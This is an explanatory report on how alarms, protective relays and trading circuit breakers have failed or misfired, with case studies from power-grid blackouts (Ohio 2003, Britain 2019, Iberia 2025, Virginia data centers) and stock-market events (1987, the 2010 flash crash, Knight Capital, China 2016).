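Badly chosen settings caused trouble on power grids long before batteries arrived. Grid operators depend on two kinds of monitors, alarms that report when a line or generator has failed and protective relays that disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. Several of the largest disturbances since 2003 happened because an alarm stopped working and nobody noticed, because thousands of relays acted at the same moment, or because the automatic defense guarded against a different danger from the one that occurred.

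### Ohio, 2003: an alarm that stopped unnoticed

FirstEnergy, a utility based in Akron, Ohio, ran the grid around Cleveland. Its control-room computers sounded an alarm and made a log entry whenever a breaker opened or a reading crossed a limit. The operators could not scan thousands of readings, so they relied on the alarms to know where to look.

On August 14, 2003, the alarm and logging software stalled at about 2:14 p.m. General Electric, which supplied it, later traced the fault to two parts of the program changing the same data at once, which left the alarm process in an endless loop. The other displays kept working and no message reported the failure, so the operators saw the same absence of alarms they would have seen if the grid were healthy.

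Unprocessed events piled up until the server failed at 2:41. A backup server took over, but the stalled alarm process moved to it with everything else, and the backup failed 13 minutes later from the same cause, a common-mode failure. The server failures triggered pages to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the servers by 3:08. The alarms still didn't work, but the staff didn't ask the operators about them.

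The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) conducted the official investigation. These are the main events in its chronology.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 | The alarm software stalls. |
| 2:32 | A neighboring utility calls about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm and find nothing wrong. |
| 3:05 | A 345-kilovolt (kV) line sags into a tree and disconnects while carrying less than half its rated load. |
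| 3:32 | A second 345 kV line touches a tree and disconnects. |
| 3:41 | A third one does the same. |
| 3:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms don't seem to be working. |
| 4:06 | The Sammis–Star line disconnects, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio. |
| 4:13 | Most of the cascade is over. |

For almost an hour and a half, the operators believed the grid was in good condition. Neighboring utilities and power stations telephoned to report signs of trouble, but the operators gave more weight to the absence of alarms. The regional coordinator should have noticed what a single utility missed, but one of its engineers had switched off the automatic runs of a program that estimates the state of the grid. He or she did this to correct a bad reading and forgot to switch them back on.

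The relay on the Sammis–Star line checked for short circuits by dividing the voltage by the current, because a short circuit makes that ratio very low. By 4:06 the line was badly overloaded and the voltage was sagging, which also made the ratio low, so the relay disconnected the line even though it had no short circuit. Shepard (2003) explains in *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault* that this closed a main path for power into northern Ohio. Similar relays opened more lines as the overload spread, and about 50 million people in eight US states and Canada lost power.

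NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and points to the decisions of the people and organizations involved. BTW Media also warns against reducing a long chain of failures in planning, maintenance and coordination to one defective program. Working alarms would not have prevented the first tree contact, but they would have given the operators an hour to respond before the loss of Sammis–Star. The investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The operators had no reason to consider such a drastic step while they thought nothing was wrong.

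The first of the investigation's 46 recommendations was to replace voluntary reliability guidelines with mandatory rules. Congress did so in 2005, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC to write and enforce the rules, subject to FERC's approval. The first rules took effect in 2007. Later standards covered tree trimming and relays that respond to an overload as if it were a short circuit. Since 2018 NERC has also required control rooms to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, much as a separate chip in a car checks the engine computer.

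### Germany's solar inverters and the 50.2 Hz threshold

Devices made by different companies can fail together if they all have the same setting. In the mid-2000s, German technical rules required owners of small solar systems to set their inverters to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. High frequency means too much generation, so switching some off is the right response. Disconnecting also kept small generators from feeding parts of the local network that had separated from the grid, where live lines could endanger repair crews.

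The setting was harmless while solar power was rare, but by the end of 2011 Germany had about 25,000 MW of it. The continental European grid keeps enough fast reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW. On a sunny day, a rise in frequency past 50.2 Hz could have disconnected several times that amount within a fraction of a second, turning a small surplus into a large shortage. The frequency had already risen higher than that in November 2006, when the European grid split into three parts and the northeastern part briefly reached about 51.4 Hz.

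Engineers replaced the sudden cutoff with a gradual reduction. From 2012, new inverters had to reduce their output by 40 percent for every hertz above 50.2, so a system producing 10 kilowatts at the threshold would still produce 8 at 50.7 Hz. Governors respond in the same proportional way. In July 2012 the German government also ordered a refit of about 315,000 existing systems larger than 10 kilowatts, which customers paid for through their electricity bills.

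Some older inverters could only switch off completely, so technicians gave them different thresholds. If 9,000 MW of inverters have thresholds spread evenly between 50.3 and 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz within that range disconnects 750 MW, which the grid can handle, instead of all 9,000 MW. Planners had long divided load shedding into blocks for the same reason. The German threshold never caused a blackout, because engineers noticed the danger in time.

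### Great Britain, August 9, 2019

Small generators in Britain had relays with a similar purpose. A relay can't directly detect whether its local network has separated from the main grid, so it relies on indirect signs. One type disconnected the generator if the timing of the voltage wave suddenly shifted, and another if the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second. A large power station failing elsewhere can produce the same signs.

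Lightning struck a transmission line north of London at 4:52 p.m. The line's protection correctly cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second. But the disturbance made the control system at the Hornsea One offshore wind farm unstable, and it shut down most of the turbines. At almost the same time, conflicting speed readings stopped a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station. The table is based on the grid operator's September 2019 report.

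| What disconnected | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small generators, after the shift in the voltage wave | 150 MW | 150 MW |
| Hornsea One | 737 MW | 887 MW |
| Little Barford's steam turbine | 244 MW | 1,131 MW |
| Small generators, after the fast fall in frequency | 350 MW | 1,481 MW |
| Little Barford's first gas turbine, about a minute later | 210 MW | 1,691 MW |

If the grid's rotors stored about 200,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 1,131 MW would make the frequency fall at about 0.14 Hz per second, just above the threshold of the second type of relay. The relays then disconnected generation when the grid was already short of it.

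The operator had about 1,000 MW of fast reserve. This reserve and other responses stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, and the frequency had begun to recover when the gas turbine failed. The frequency then fell to 48.8 Hz, where automatic load shedding cut off about 1.1 million customers. Network companies reconnected everyone within 45 minutes.

Without the small generators' 500 MW, the total loss would have been about 1,190 MW. The grid had already withstood a loss of 1,481 MW without falling to 48.8 Hz, so there would probably have been no power cut if the relays hadn't disconnected those generators. The relays may have disconnected more than 500 MW, because the grid operator couldn't see most small generators and had to estimate how many had disconnected.

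About 60 commuter trains from one Siemens family also shared a threshold, and shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz. Drivers could not restart some of them, so passengers waited for a technician with a laptop.

Britain then sped up a program to reset or replace the generators' relays. The new setting allows frequency to change by up to 1 Hz per second, eight times the old limit, and the program removed the relays that reacted to a shift in the voltage wave. These changes reduce false alarms but somewhat increase the risk of missing a real separation.

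### Virginia's data centers

The same thing can happen with equipment that uses power. On July 10, 2024, a device that protects against lightning failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it, since most short circuits, such as those from lightning or a falling branch, clear by themselves. This one did not clear, and according to NERC's *Incident Review*, the switches at each end of the line tried to reconnect it three times. The first attempts at the two ends were simultaneous, so the original short circuit and the reconnection attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second.

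Data centers have batteries to carry them through such dips, and most return to the grid within moments. But many also had a control that counted the dips. Typically, after three within a minute, it switched the data center to its backup supply until someone reconnected it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 MW disconnected when the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first. The total reached about 1,500 MW, and much of it stayed off the grid for hours.

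No relay on the line malfunctioned, and the data centers' equipment worked as its owners intended. Each owner could reasonably take three dips in a minute as a sign that the supply was unreliable. Switching to backup power was safe for each data center, but not for the grid if they all switched at once. NERC attributes most of the loss to the way the counters interacted with the line's automatic reconnection. Some of it came from a type of backup system that starts a diesel engine after a single dip and usually needs a person to switch it back.

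Losing customers on this scale leaves the grid with too much power, so frequency and voltage rise. This time the frequency peaked at only 60.047 Hz and the voltage at 7 percent above normal, and operators corrected the voltage. But a similar event followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230 kV line. Data centers again disconnected during the attempts to reconnect the line, which raised the voltage so high that a second group disconnected.

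Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, puts the total load lost at about 3,800 MW. Wharton works for PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States. PJM's area control error, the imbalance that automatic generation control (AGC) corrects, jumped from −246 to +3,928 MW within a minute. Operators and automatic controls brought it back within the allowed range in nine minutes. The findings are preliminary. PJM thinks the voltage sensitivity of the data centers' equipment probably caused the loss, but has not said how much of it came from equipment counting voltage dips.

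Wind and solar inverters on PJM's grid also used to disconnect during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members adopted voluntary guidelines for them in 2019, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. At the committee meeting that reviewed the 2026 event, chair Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centers were "disconnecting too early".

### What regulators have required of data centers

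For nearly two years after the 2024 event, NERC mainly investigated and issued recommendations. In May 2026 it sent grid companies its highest level of alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026). The alert's seven actions include collecting data centers' protection settings, testing new sites before they enter service and installing equipment to record how they behave during faults. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by August 3, but they faced no penalty for not taking the actions, and the data centers themselves had no duty under the alert.

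FERC wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines offered. In July 2026, six days before the largest event, its *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) gave NERC until the end of the year to propose mandatory standards. NERC (2026) drafted rules on how data centers connect, what information they share with operators and how they coordinate their protection with the grid's. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the rules passed their final industry ballot in October and would cover sites of at least 50 MW on lines of at least 100 kV. NERC sent them to FERC in November.

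This first set of standards doesn't specify how deep or long a voltage dip a data center must withstand without disconnecting. NERC expects to add that in 2027, but on November 16 PJM asked FERC to let its own requirements take effect on January 16, 2027. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) says existing sites would have at least a year to comply, and that the rules would have reduced the effects of the July event. That seems likely, since the rules directly address premature disconnection. But PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of large data centers and similar sites, and until they comply, another fault could cause the same kind of disconnection.

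### Spain and Portugal, 2025: a defense against the wrong danger

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

Voltage on a transmission grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Long transmission lines that carry little current supply it and raise the voltage. Generators can absorb reactive power, as can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

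That morning, power had begun to swing across the European grid. The operators' countermeasures stopped the swings but reduced the flow on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage was low during the swings. In Spain, people switch these reactors by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected, and operators didn't have time to connect the rest.

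Other means of controlling voltage were weak too. Most wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage and absorbed less whenever they cut production. Conventional plants were required to adjust, but some did not comply, and the requirement set no speed of response and carried no financial penalty. Portugal limited its 400 kV grid to 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV, which left little margin before generators' protective relays would act.

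At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada disconnected, taking 355 MW of generation offline. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and other relays disconnected their generators. The grid lost another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. Each relay protected its own equipment but made further disconnections more likely. Many relays had settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs, so some generators may have disconnected too soon.

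With so much generation gone, the frequency fell. Within about two seconds, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and the lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Automatic load shedding acted as designed, but the panel found that it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps restore frequency, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. By then, generators were disconnecting faster than any operator could have responded.

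The panel recommends extending the automatic defense plan to cover fast changes in voltage, improving voltage control, and correcting relay settings. ENTSO-E stresses that the technology to do this already exists. Spain's regulator had approved rules in June 2025 that let renewable plants actively control voltage.

The report leaves it to national authorities to assign legal responsibility. The Spanish government's inquiry had found in 2025 that too few plants able to control voltage were available, and criticized both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and power companies. According to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, Red Eléctrica, which had a place on the expert panel, denied any wrongdoing. It blamed plants that had not controlled voltage as required or had disconnected too early, while the power companies blamed its management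 of the grid.

Politicians also disagree about renewable energy. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's reliance on it and the planned closure of nuclear plants, while the government and some experts reject the connection. The panel found that renewable plants contributed to the blackout, largely because of how Spain's rules had them operate, and that conventional plants also fell short. The role of rooftop solar is less certain. The panel estimated how many systems under 1 MW disconnected, but its direct evidence for household systems came from one inverter company.

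Digital Substation puts the time needed to restore supply at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

### Ukraine, 2015: restoring power by hand

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They had entered the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen the passwords for remote access. That afternoon they used the companies' own control software to open breakers at about 30 substations. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across a screen and could not regain control.

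The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They erased data on the operators' computers and flooded a call center with calls so customers couldn't report outages. They also damaged the software in the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators couldn't control the breakers remotely even after their computers were working again.

Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They could do this because the companies still had people who knew how and the breakers could work without the computers. The attack had also left the power stations and the high-voltage transmission grid running, so the crews only had to reconnect customers to a working supply, which is much easier than restarting a whole country's grid. They also had hours to do it, unlike the pilots of Air France 447.

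Manual operation was slower and needed far more people than remote control, but the companies ran many of the affected substations by hand for months while they replaced the damaged equipment.

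## Trading circuit breakers: what they do and how they have failed

Automatic trading halts, or circuit breakers, are practical because a halted market is close to a safe state. (Some people now use the same name for proposed ways to stop AI agents.) Stopping a stock exchange for 15 minutes does much less harm than shutting down a power grid, which operators have to repair while it runs because they are trying to avoid cutting off every customer. Still, an investor who needs cash to repay a loan can't sell during a halt, and the fear of getting stuck can make people sell beforehand.

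A circuit breaker also has less information to act on than a governor or a relay. A European generator should run at 50 Hz, but nobody knows the correct price of a share, so the breaker can measure only how far or how fast the price has moved, not how far it is from the correct price. This measurement doesn't distinguish a panic from a reaction to bad news.

### From the trading floor to computers

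Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) once had a specialist, a trader who matched buyers with sellers and had a duty to trade with the firm's own money when buyers or sellers were missing. On the rival Nasdaq market, dealers did similar work by telephone. Both were market makers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. For example, a market maker might bid $24.95 for a share and offer it at $25.05. If several sellers arrive in a row, the market maker ends up with too many shares and lowers both prices to attract buyers. This is a control loop in which the market maker adjusts prices to keep its own holdings close to a set point near zero. Other investors benefit because somebody is nearly always willing to trade.

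Computers took over most of this work between the late 1990s and 2010. Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011) dates the change from 1998, when US regulators introduced rules for electronic trading systems outside the traditional exchanges. It estimates that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, went from less than 10 percent of US share trading to more than 70 percent in about a decade. Other estimates are lower, but no one disputes that their share rose. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century* attributes the change to electronic firms making trading cheaper for investors, which drove out most traditional dealers.

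The electronic firms provided a cheaper service than the specialists but had weaker obligations. Specialists had a formal duty to keep trading in a falling market, although some failed to do so in 1987, while many of the electronic firms were free to stop.

### The 1987 crash and the Brady Commission

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. Human market makers still handled most of the trading, but selling rules calculated by computer added to the pressure on them. The most important was portfolio insurance, a method of limiting losses by selling stocks, or futures contracts on them, as the market falls.

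In one simple version, a fund worth $100 million must never drop below $80 million, and it holds stocks worth five times the amount by which its value exceeds $80 million. It therefore starts with all $100 million in stocks. If the market falls 5 percent, the fund is worth $95 million, the excess shrinks to $15 million, and the fund can hold only $75 million in stocks. It has to sell $20 million worth at once. Unlike a governor, this rule moves prices further in the direction they are already going. When many funds follow it, each fund's sales lower prices, which prompts the others to sell.

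President Reagan appointed a commission under Nicholas Brady, an investment banker, to find out what had happened. The commission, formally the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), reported on January 8, 1988, after two months' work. WatersTechnology's *Brady Panel Recommendations Leave Room For Interpretation* notes that investors' trouble reaching the market is a theme throughout the report. Trading halts, overloaded computers and unanswered telephones all contributed to the fall.

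The commission nevertheless recommended planned trading halts, because its objection was to unplanned ones. When one market stops and another stays open, sellers crowd into the open one, and nobody knows when the closed one will reopen. A planned halt would cover stocks, options and futures together, for a known time. During it, firms could settle debts and check that their trading partners were solvent, and exchanges could publicize how many shares lacked a buyer. Gould (1988), testifying for the Working Group of senior financial officials set up by the president, told Congress that the group had taken up coordinated circuit breakers from the Brady report and others. A later Working Group staff report describes the aim as replacing "ad hoc and destabilizing halts" with orderly ones.

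The exchanges adopted the first rules in 1988, which would halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, then about 12 percent. Connault's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* gives October 27, 1997, as the only time the breaker acted before 2020. The exchanges had raised the trigger to 350 points by then, but the Dow had more than tripled, so 350 points was only about 4.5 percent. Trading resumed after half an hour, but the Dow quickly fell to the next trigger, at 550 points, and trading stopped for the day. As the index rose, the threshold had become tighter in percentage terms without anyone deciding that it should. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages.

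### May 6, 2010

The next major test came on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when trading was mostly automatic. US stock prices fell by several percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. They released their findings on September 30, according to CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

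The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official reconstruction.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Worries about European debt have already reduced standing orders to buy E-minis from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion. |
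| 2:32 | A fund manager's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth $4.1 billion. |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have bought about 3,300 contracts, sell 2,000 of them. The E-mini falls about 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. The price falls another 1.7 percent, and standing buy orders shrink to $58 million. |
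| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. The price then stabilizes and rises. |
| 2:51 | The fund manager's program finishes selling, in a rising market. |
| 3:00 | Most of the disorder in individual stocks is over. |

The selling program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A person selling by hand might have slowed down when buyers became scarce. Volume was a poor measure that afternoon of how much more the market could absorb. When fast traders exchanged 27,000 contracts among themselves, the 9 percent rule called for selling about 2,400 more, although hardly any new buyers had arrived. The program finished in about 20 minutes, while the same fund manager had once taken five hours to make a sale of similar size partly by hand.

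The pause came from a device that the exchange had built for the narrower purpose of interrupting chains of stop orders. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, so one sale can push the price low enough to trigger a stop order, and that sale can trigger another. CFTC chairman Gary Gensler explained in May 2010 that the exchange's computer checks for such a chain and pauses trading if it would move the price beyond a set amount, which for the E-mini was 6 index points. During a pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but the computer completes no trades. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange's owner, CME Group, said that just before this pause the price had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts.

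Individual stocks had no such coordinated pause, and their crisis began as the futures were about to recover. Many trading firms had automatic shutoffs that stopped their programs when prices moved strangely. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would cancel the day's trades, and how much the firm had already lost. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could manage only a few stocks. Each shutoff protected its own firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as the data centers in Virginia protected themselves by leaving the grid together.

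With so few real offers left, some orders were filled at stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers had posted only to satisfy a rule that they always quote something. Shares of well-known companies sold for a penny or for $100,000. That evening, the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds because their prices were more than 60 percent away from earlier ones. The market-wide breaker, which then required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, never tripped.

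### How much the five-second pause achieved

The regulators concluded that the pause gave traders time to rethink and programs time to reset. CME Group (2010) also said its safeguards had operated as designed. The best evidence for their view is the pace of the big seller's program. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause (about 2,700 a minute) and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it (about 6,700 a minute). Prices fell before the pause and rose after it even though the program was selling faster, so the market recovered because buyers came back.

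The five-second pause may not have brought the buyers back. The E-mini had dropped about 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and the low price alone would have attracted some of them. Individual stocks had no such pause and recovered more slowly, but this is weak evidence that the pause helped, because stock trading differed from futures trading in other ways. The pause probably did help, since it did almost no harm and came when the order book was nearly empty, but nobody can say whether the market would have turned a few seconds later without it.

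CME Group disputed the blame that regulators put on the fund manager. In the part of its reply reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's volume. But much of that volume came from fast traders trading the same contracts back and forth. It is fairer to compare the fund with other investors who were reducing their holdings. Together, they and the fund had sold about 80,000 contracts net by 2:45, of which the fund sold 35,000, or 44 percent.

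US prosecutors later charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his home in London, with placing large computer-generated sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if the market had more sellers than it did. He pleaded guilty in 2016. How much his orders contributed to the crash remains in dispute.

### Price bands for single stocks

By June 2010, the SEC and the exchanges had introduced the first circuit breaker for individual stocks. It stopped trading in a stock for five minutes after the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Because it acted only after a bad trade had happened, it couldn't prevent that trade, and a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. The Limit Up/Limit Down Plan, which the SEC approved in 2012 and made permanent in 2019, blocks such trades before they happen.

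A data processor run for the exchanges calculates a reference price for each stock, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. For most large stocks, trades must stay within 5 percent of that price. In the LULD Plan's example, a stock with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The processor changes the reference price only if the average has moved by at least 1 percent. If bad news pulls the average down to $24.60, a drop of 1.6 percent, the new band runs from $23.37 to $25.83.

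If the lowest offer falls to $23.37, the stock enters a limit state. Traders then have 15 seconds to clear all the offers at that price, either by buying the shares or by cancelling the offers. If any remain, the exchange where the stock is listed pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five. A careless order that would have sold the stock for a penny in 2010 now waits instead of executing at that price.

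The band follows the price, so it limits how fast a stock can fall but not how far. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average is roughly the price from two and a half minutes earlier. To reach the band, the stock has to lose 5 percent in that time, or about 2 percent a minute. A slower fall never triggers a pause. That suits a device meant to catch accidents, because a stock's loss of a third of its value over an afternoon is usually not an accident.

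Smaller stocks have a 10 percent band, and for large stocks the band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day. Exchange-traded funds hold a basket of investments and trade like a single share, and the exchanges have proposed putting nearly all of them in the group with the narrower band. The LULD Plan's proposal would widen the band for funds that use borrowing to multiply their returns.

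### Market-wide halts

A separate breaker measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. On November 5, 2026, the index fell 4.36 percent to 7,353.73, its biggest one-day loss since April 2025, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安* (2026). The previous close was therefore about 7,689, which gives the following triggers for that day.

| Fall from previous close | Index level on November 5, 2026 | What happens |
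|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | 7,151 | All US stock and stock-option trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13 percent | 6,689 | The same again |
| 20 percent | 6,151 | Trading ends for the day |

The S&P 500 fell 3.7 percent on November 20 (Associated Press, *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative*, 2026), closing about 200 points above the first circuit-breaker trigger. No market-wide halt appears to have occurred since March 2020, when there were four in ten days.

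The rules have changed little since then. They had been running as a trial, and the exchanges asked to make them permanent. The SEC hesitated because the proposed testing requirement included no continuing check on whether the design was still suitable. NYSE revised the proposal, and the SEC (2022) approved it that March.

People still carry out part of a market-wide halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes how NYSE opens a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators as a halt approaches. Software then stops trading in more than 9,000 stocks, but in March 2020 CME's staff halted the related futures by hand when they heard the announcement on the call. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts changed hands.

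### Knight Capital, 2012

A circuit breaker triggered by price changes can miss ruinous trading by a single firm. Knight Capital was one of the largest US stock traders. On August 1, 2012, it started using new software for a NYSE program, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. An instruction meant for the new software activated an old, unused function on that server. The function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

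In 45 minutes, the server sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies and owed about $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others, according to SEC figures quoted by Courthouse News. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million and took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

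Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, by contrast, got no alarm because their software had stalled.

Once trading began, they could see the positions piling up but didn't know why. They made a reasonable guess and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, but this made the fault worse by starting the old function on those servers too. Orders kept going out while they tested the guess.

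An automatic limit would have been much more useful than a quicker diagnosis. The SEC's order records that the account holding the unwanted stock had a limit of $2 million. Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second, so it passed that limit almost at once. But no software enforced the limit. The firm's risk monitor had no connection to the system that sent orders, as Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* notes, so it could display the exposure but not stop it.

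The SEC had adopted its market access rule in 2010 to require this kind of control. Brokers must have automatic checks that reject any order that would exceed preset limits or is obviously wrong before it reaches an exchange. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The exchanges' breakers were little help that morning because the index barely moved and the single-stock breakers then in use didn't operate in the first 15 minutes of trading.

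### August 24, 2015: halts that spread

Price bands also caused problems when many of them triggered pauses at once. On August 24, 2015, US stocks opened much lower after a sharp fall in Chinese shares. The SEC's staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and funds, most of them in exchange-traded funds.

Such a fund normally trades close to the value of the shares it holds because market makers profit from any gap. If the fund costs $95 and the shares it holds are worth $100, a market maker buys the fund, sells those shares and keeps the difference. This works only when both the fund and the shares are trading. On August 24, many NYSE stocks were slow to open and others were paused, so market makers could neither calculate what a fund was worth nor sell the shares it held to protect themselves. Many of them offered very low prices or withdrew. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by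 as much as 26 percent that morning, while the index itself never lost much more than 5 percent.

The bands then slowed the recovery. They worked as designed, but they were set around a reference price that was wrong. Suppose a fund worth $100 has fallen to $70 because its buyers have vanished, and its band is 10 percent wide on each side. It can rise only to $77 before trading pauses. If it reopens near $77, the next limits are about $85 and then $93, so it goes through three pauses of at least five minutes each before it can reach $100.

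Each pause made sense for the individual stock or fund, but nobody had planned for hundreds of pauses at once. The exchanges later changed how stocks reopen. Other exchanges now wait for the listing exchange to reopen a stock, and the listing exchange can extend the pause if buy and sell orders still don't match. If a stock has no opening trade, its first reference price for the day is now the previous day's close, so a strange opening quote is less likely to distort it.

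### China, January 2016

China introduced a market-wide breaker on the first trading day of 2016, after a turbulent 2015. A 5 percent fall in an index of 300 large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall would end it for the day. The index hit both limits on January 4. On January 7 it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening, and the loss reached 7 percent within a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that night, after four trading days.

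The design gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly. When trading resumed after a 5 percent fall, investors knew that a further 2 percent would stop them from selling until the next day, and that everyone else knew it too. Economists call this the magnet effect, because a price near the trigger seems to be drawn toward it. China's regulator mentioned the effect when it dropped the breaker. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts did not stabilize the market, but delayed price adjustment and added to volatility and speculation.

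Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, factory surveys were poor, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. These could explain a 5 percent fall, but they don't so easily explain a further 2 percent fall within a minute or two after a 15-minute pause.

### June 3, 2024: a fault in the bands

In all these cases the breakers received accurate prices. On June 3, 2024, however, the system that calculates the price bands for NYSE-listed stocks published wrong bands, apparently because of a new software release. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed at more than $620,000 the previous Friday, appeared to trade at $185.10, a loss of 99.97 percent. Trading halted in about 40 stocks. The operators switched to a backup data center that still ran the old software, and NYSE canceled the false Berkshire trades.

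Every exchange got its price bands from the same processor, so there was no independent calculation to check the bad one against. This was a common-mode failure, and the backup helped only because it had not yet received the update.

The halt didn't protect everyone either. It gave people time to think, but the last price they could see, $185.10, was false. Berkshire shares stayed halted for well over an hour, and some customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers placed orders to buy at whatever price the market offered. When trading resumed, these orders drove the price as high as $741,971. NYSE refused to cancel the purchases, and Interactive Brokers reported a loss of about $48 million from covering them.

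### Do halts calm markets?

Most of the evidence on market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6 percent |
| March 12 | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5 percent |
| March 16 | 9:30 a.m., one second after the opening | −12 percent |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2 percent |

The exchanges' MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. Soon after trading resumed, volatility fell to about the level of other volatile days that spring. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On most of the days with halts, rapid price rises triggered more of the subsequent single-stock pauses than rapid falls did.

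This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. Three of the halts came in the first six minutes of trading, when prices are usually most erratic and would have settled somewhat anyway. The group compared the halt days with other days, but it couldn't observe what would have happened on the same morning without a halt. Its members also run the system they were judging. The review does show convincingly that the halt mechanism worked, with thousands of stocks stopping and restarting on time.

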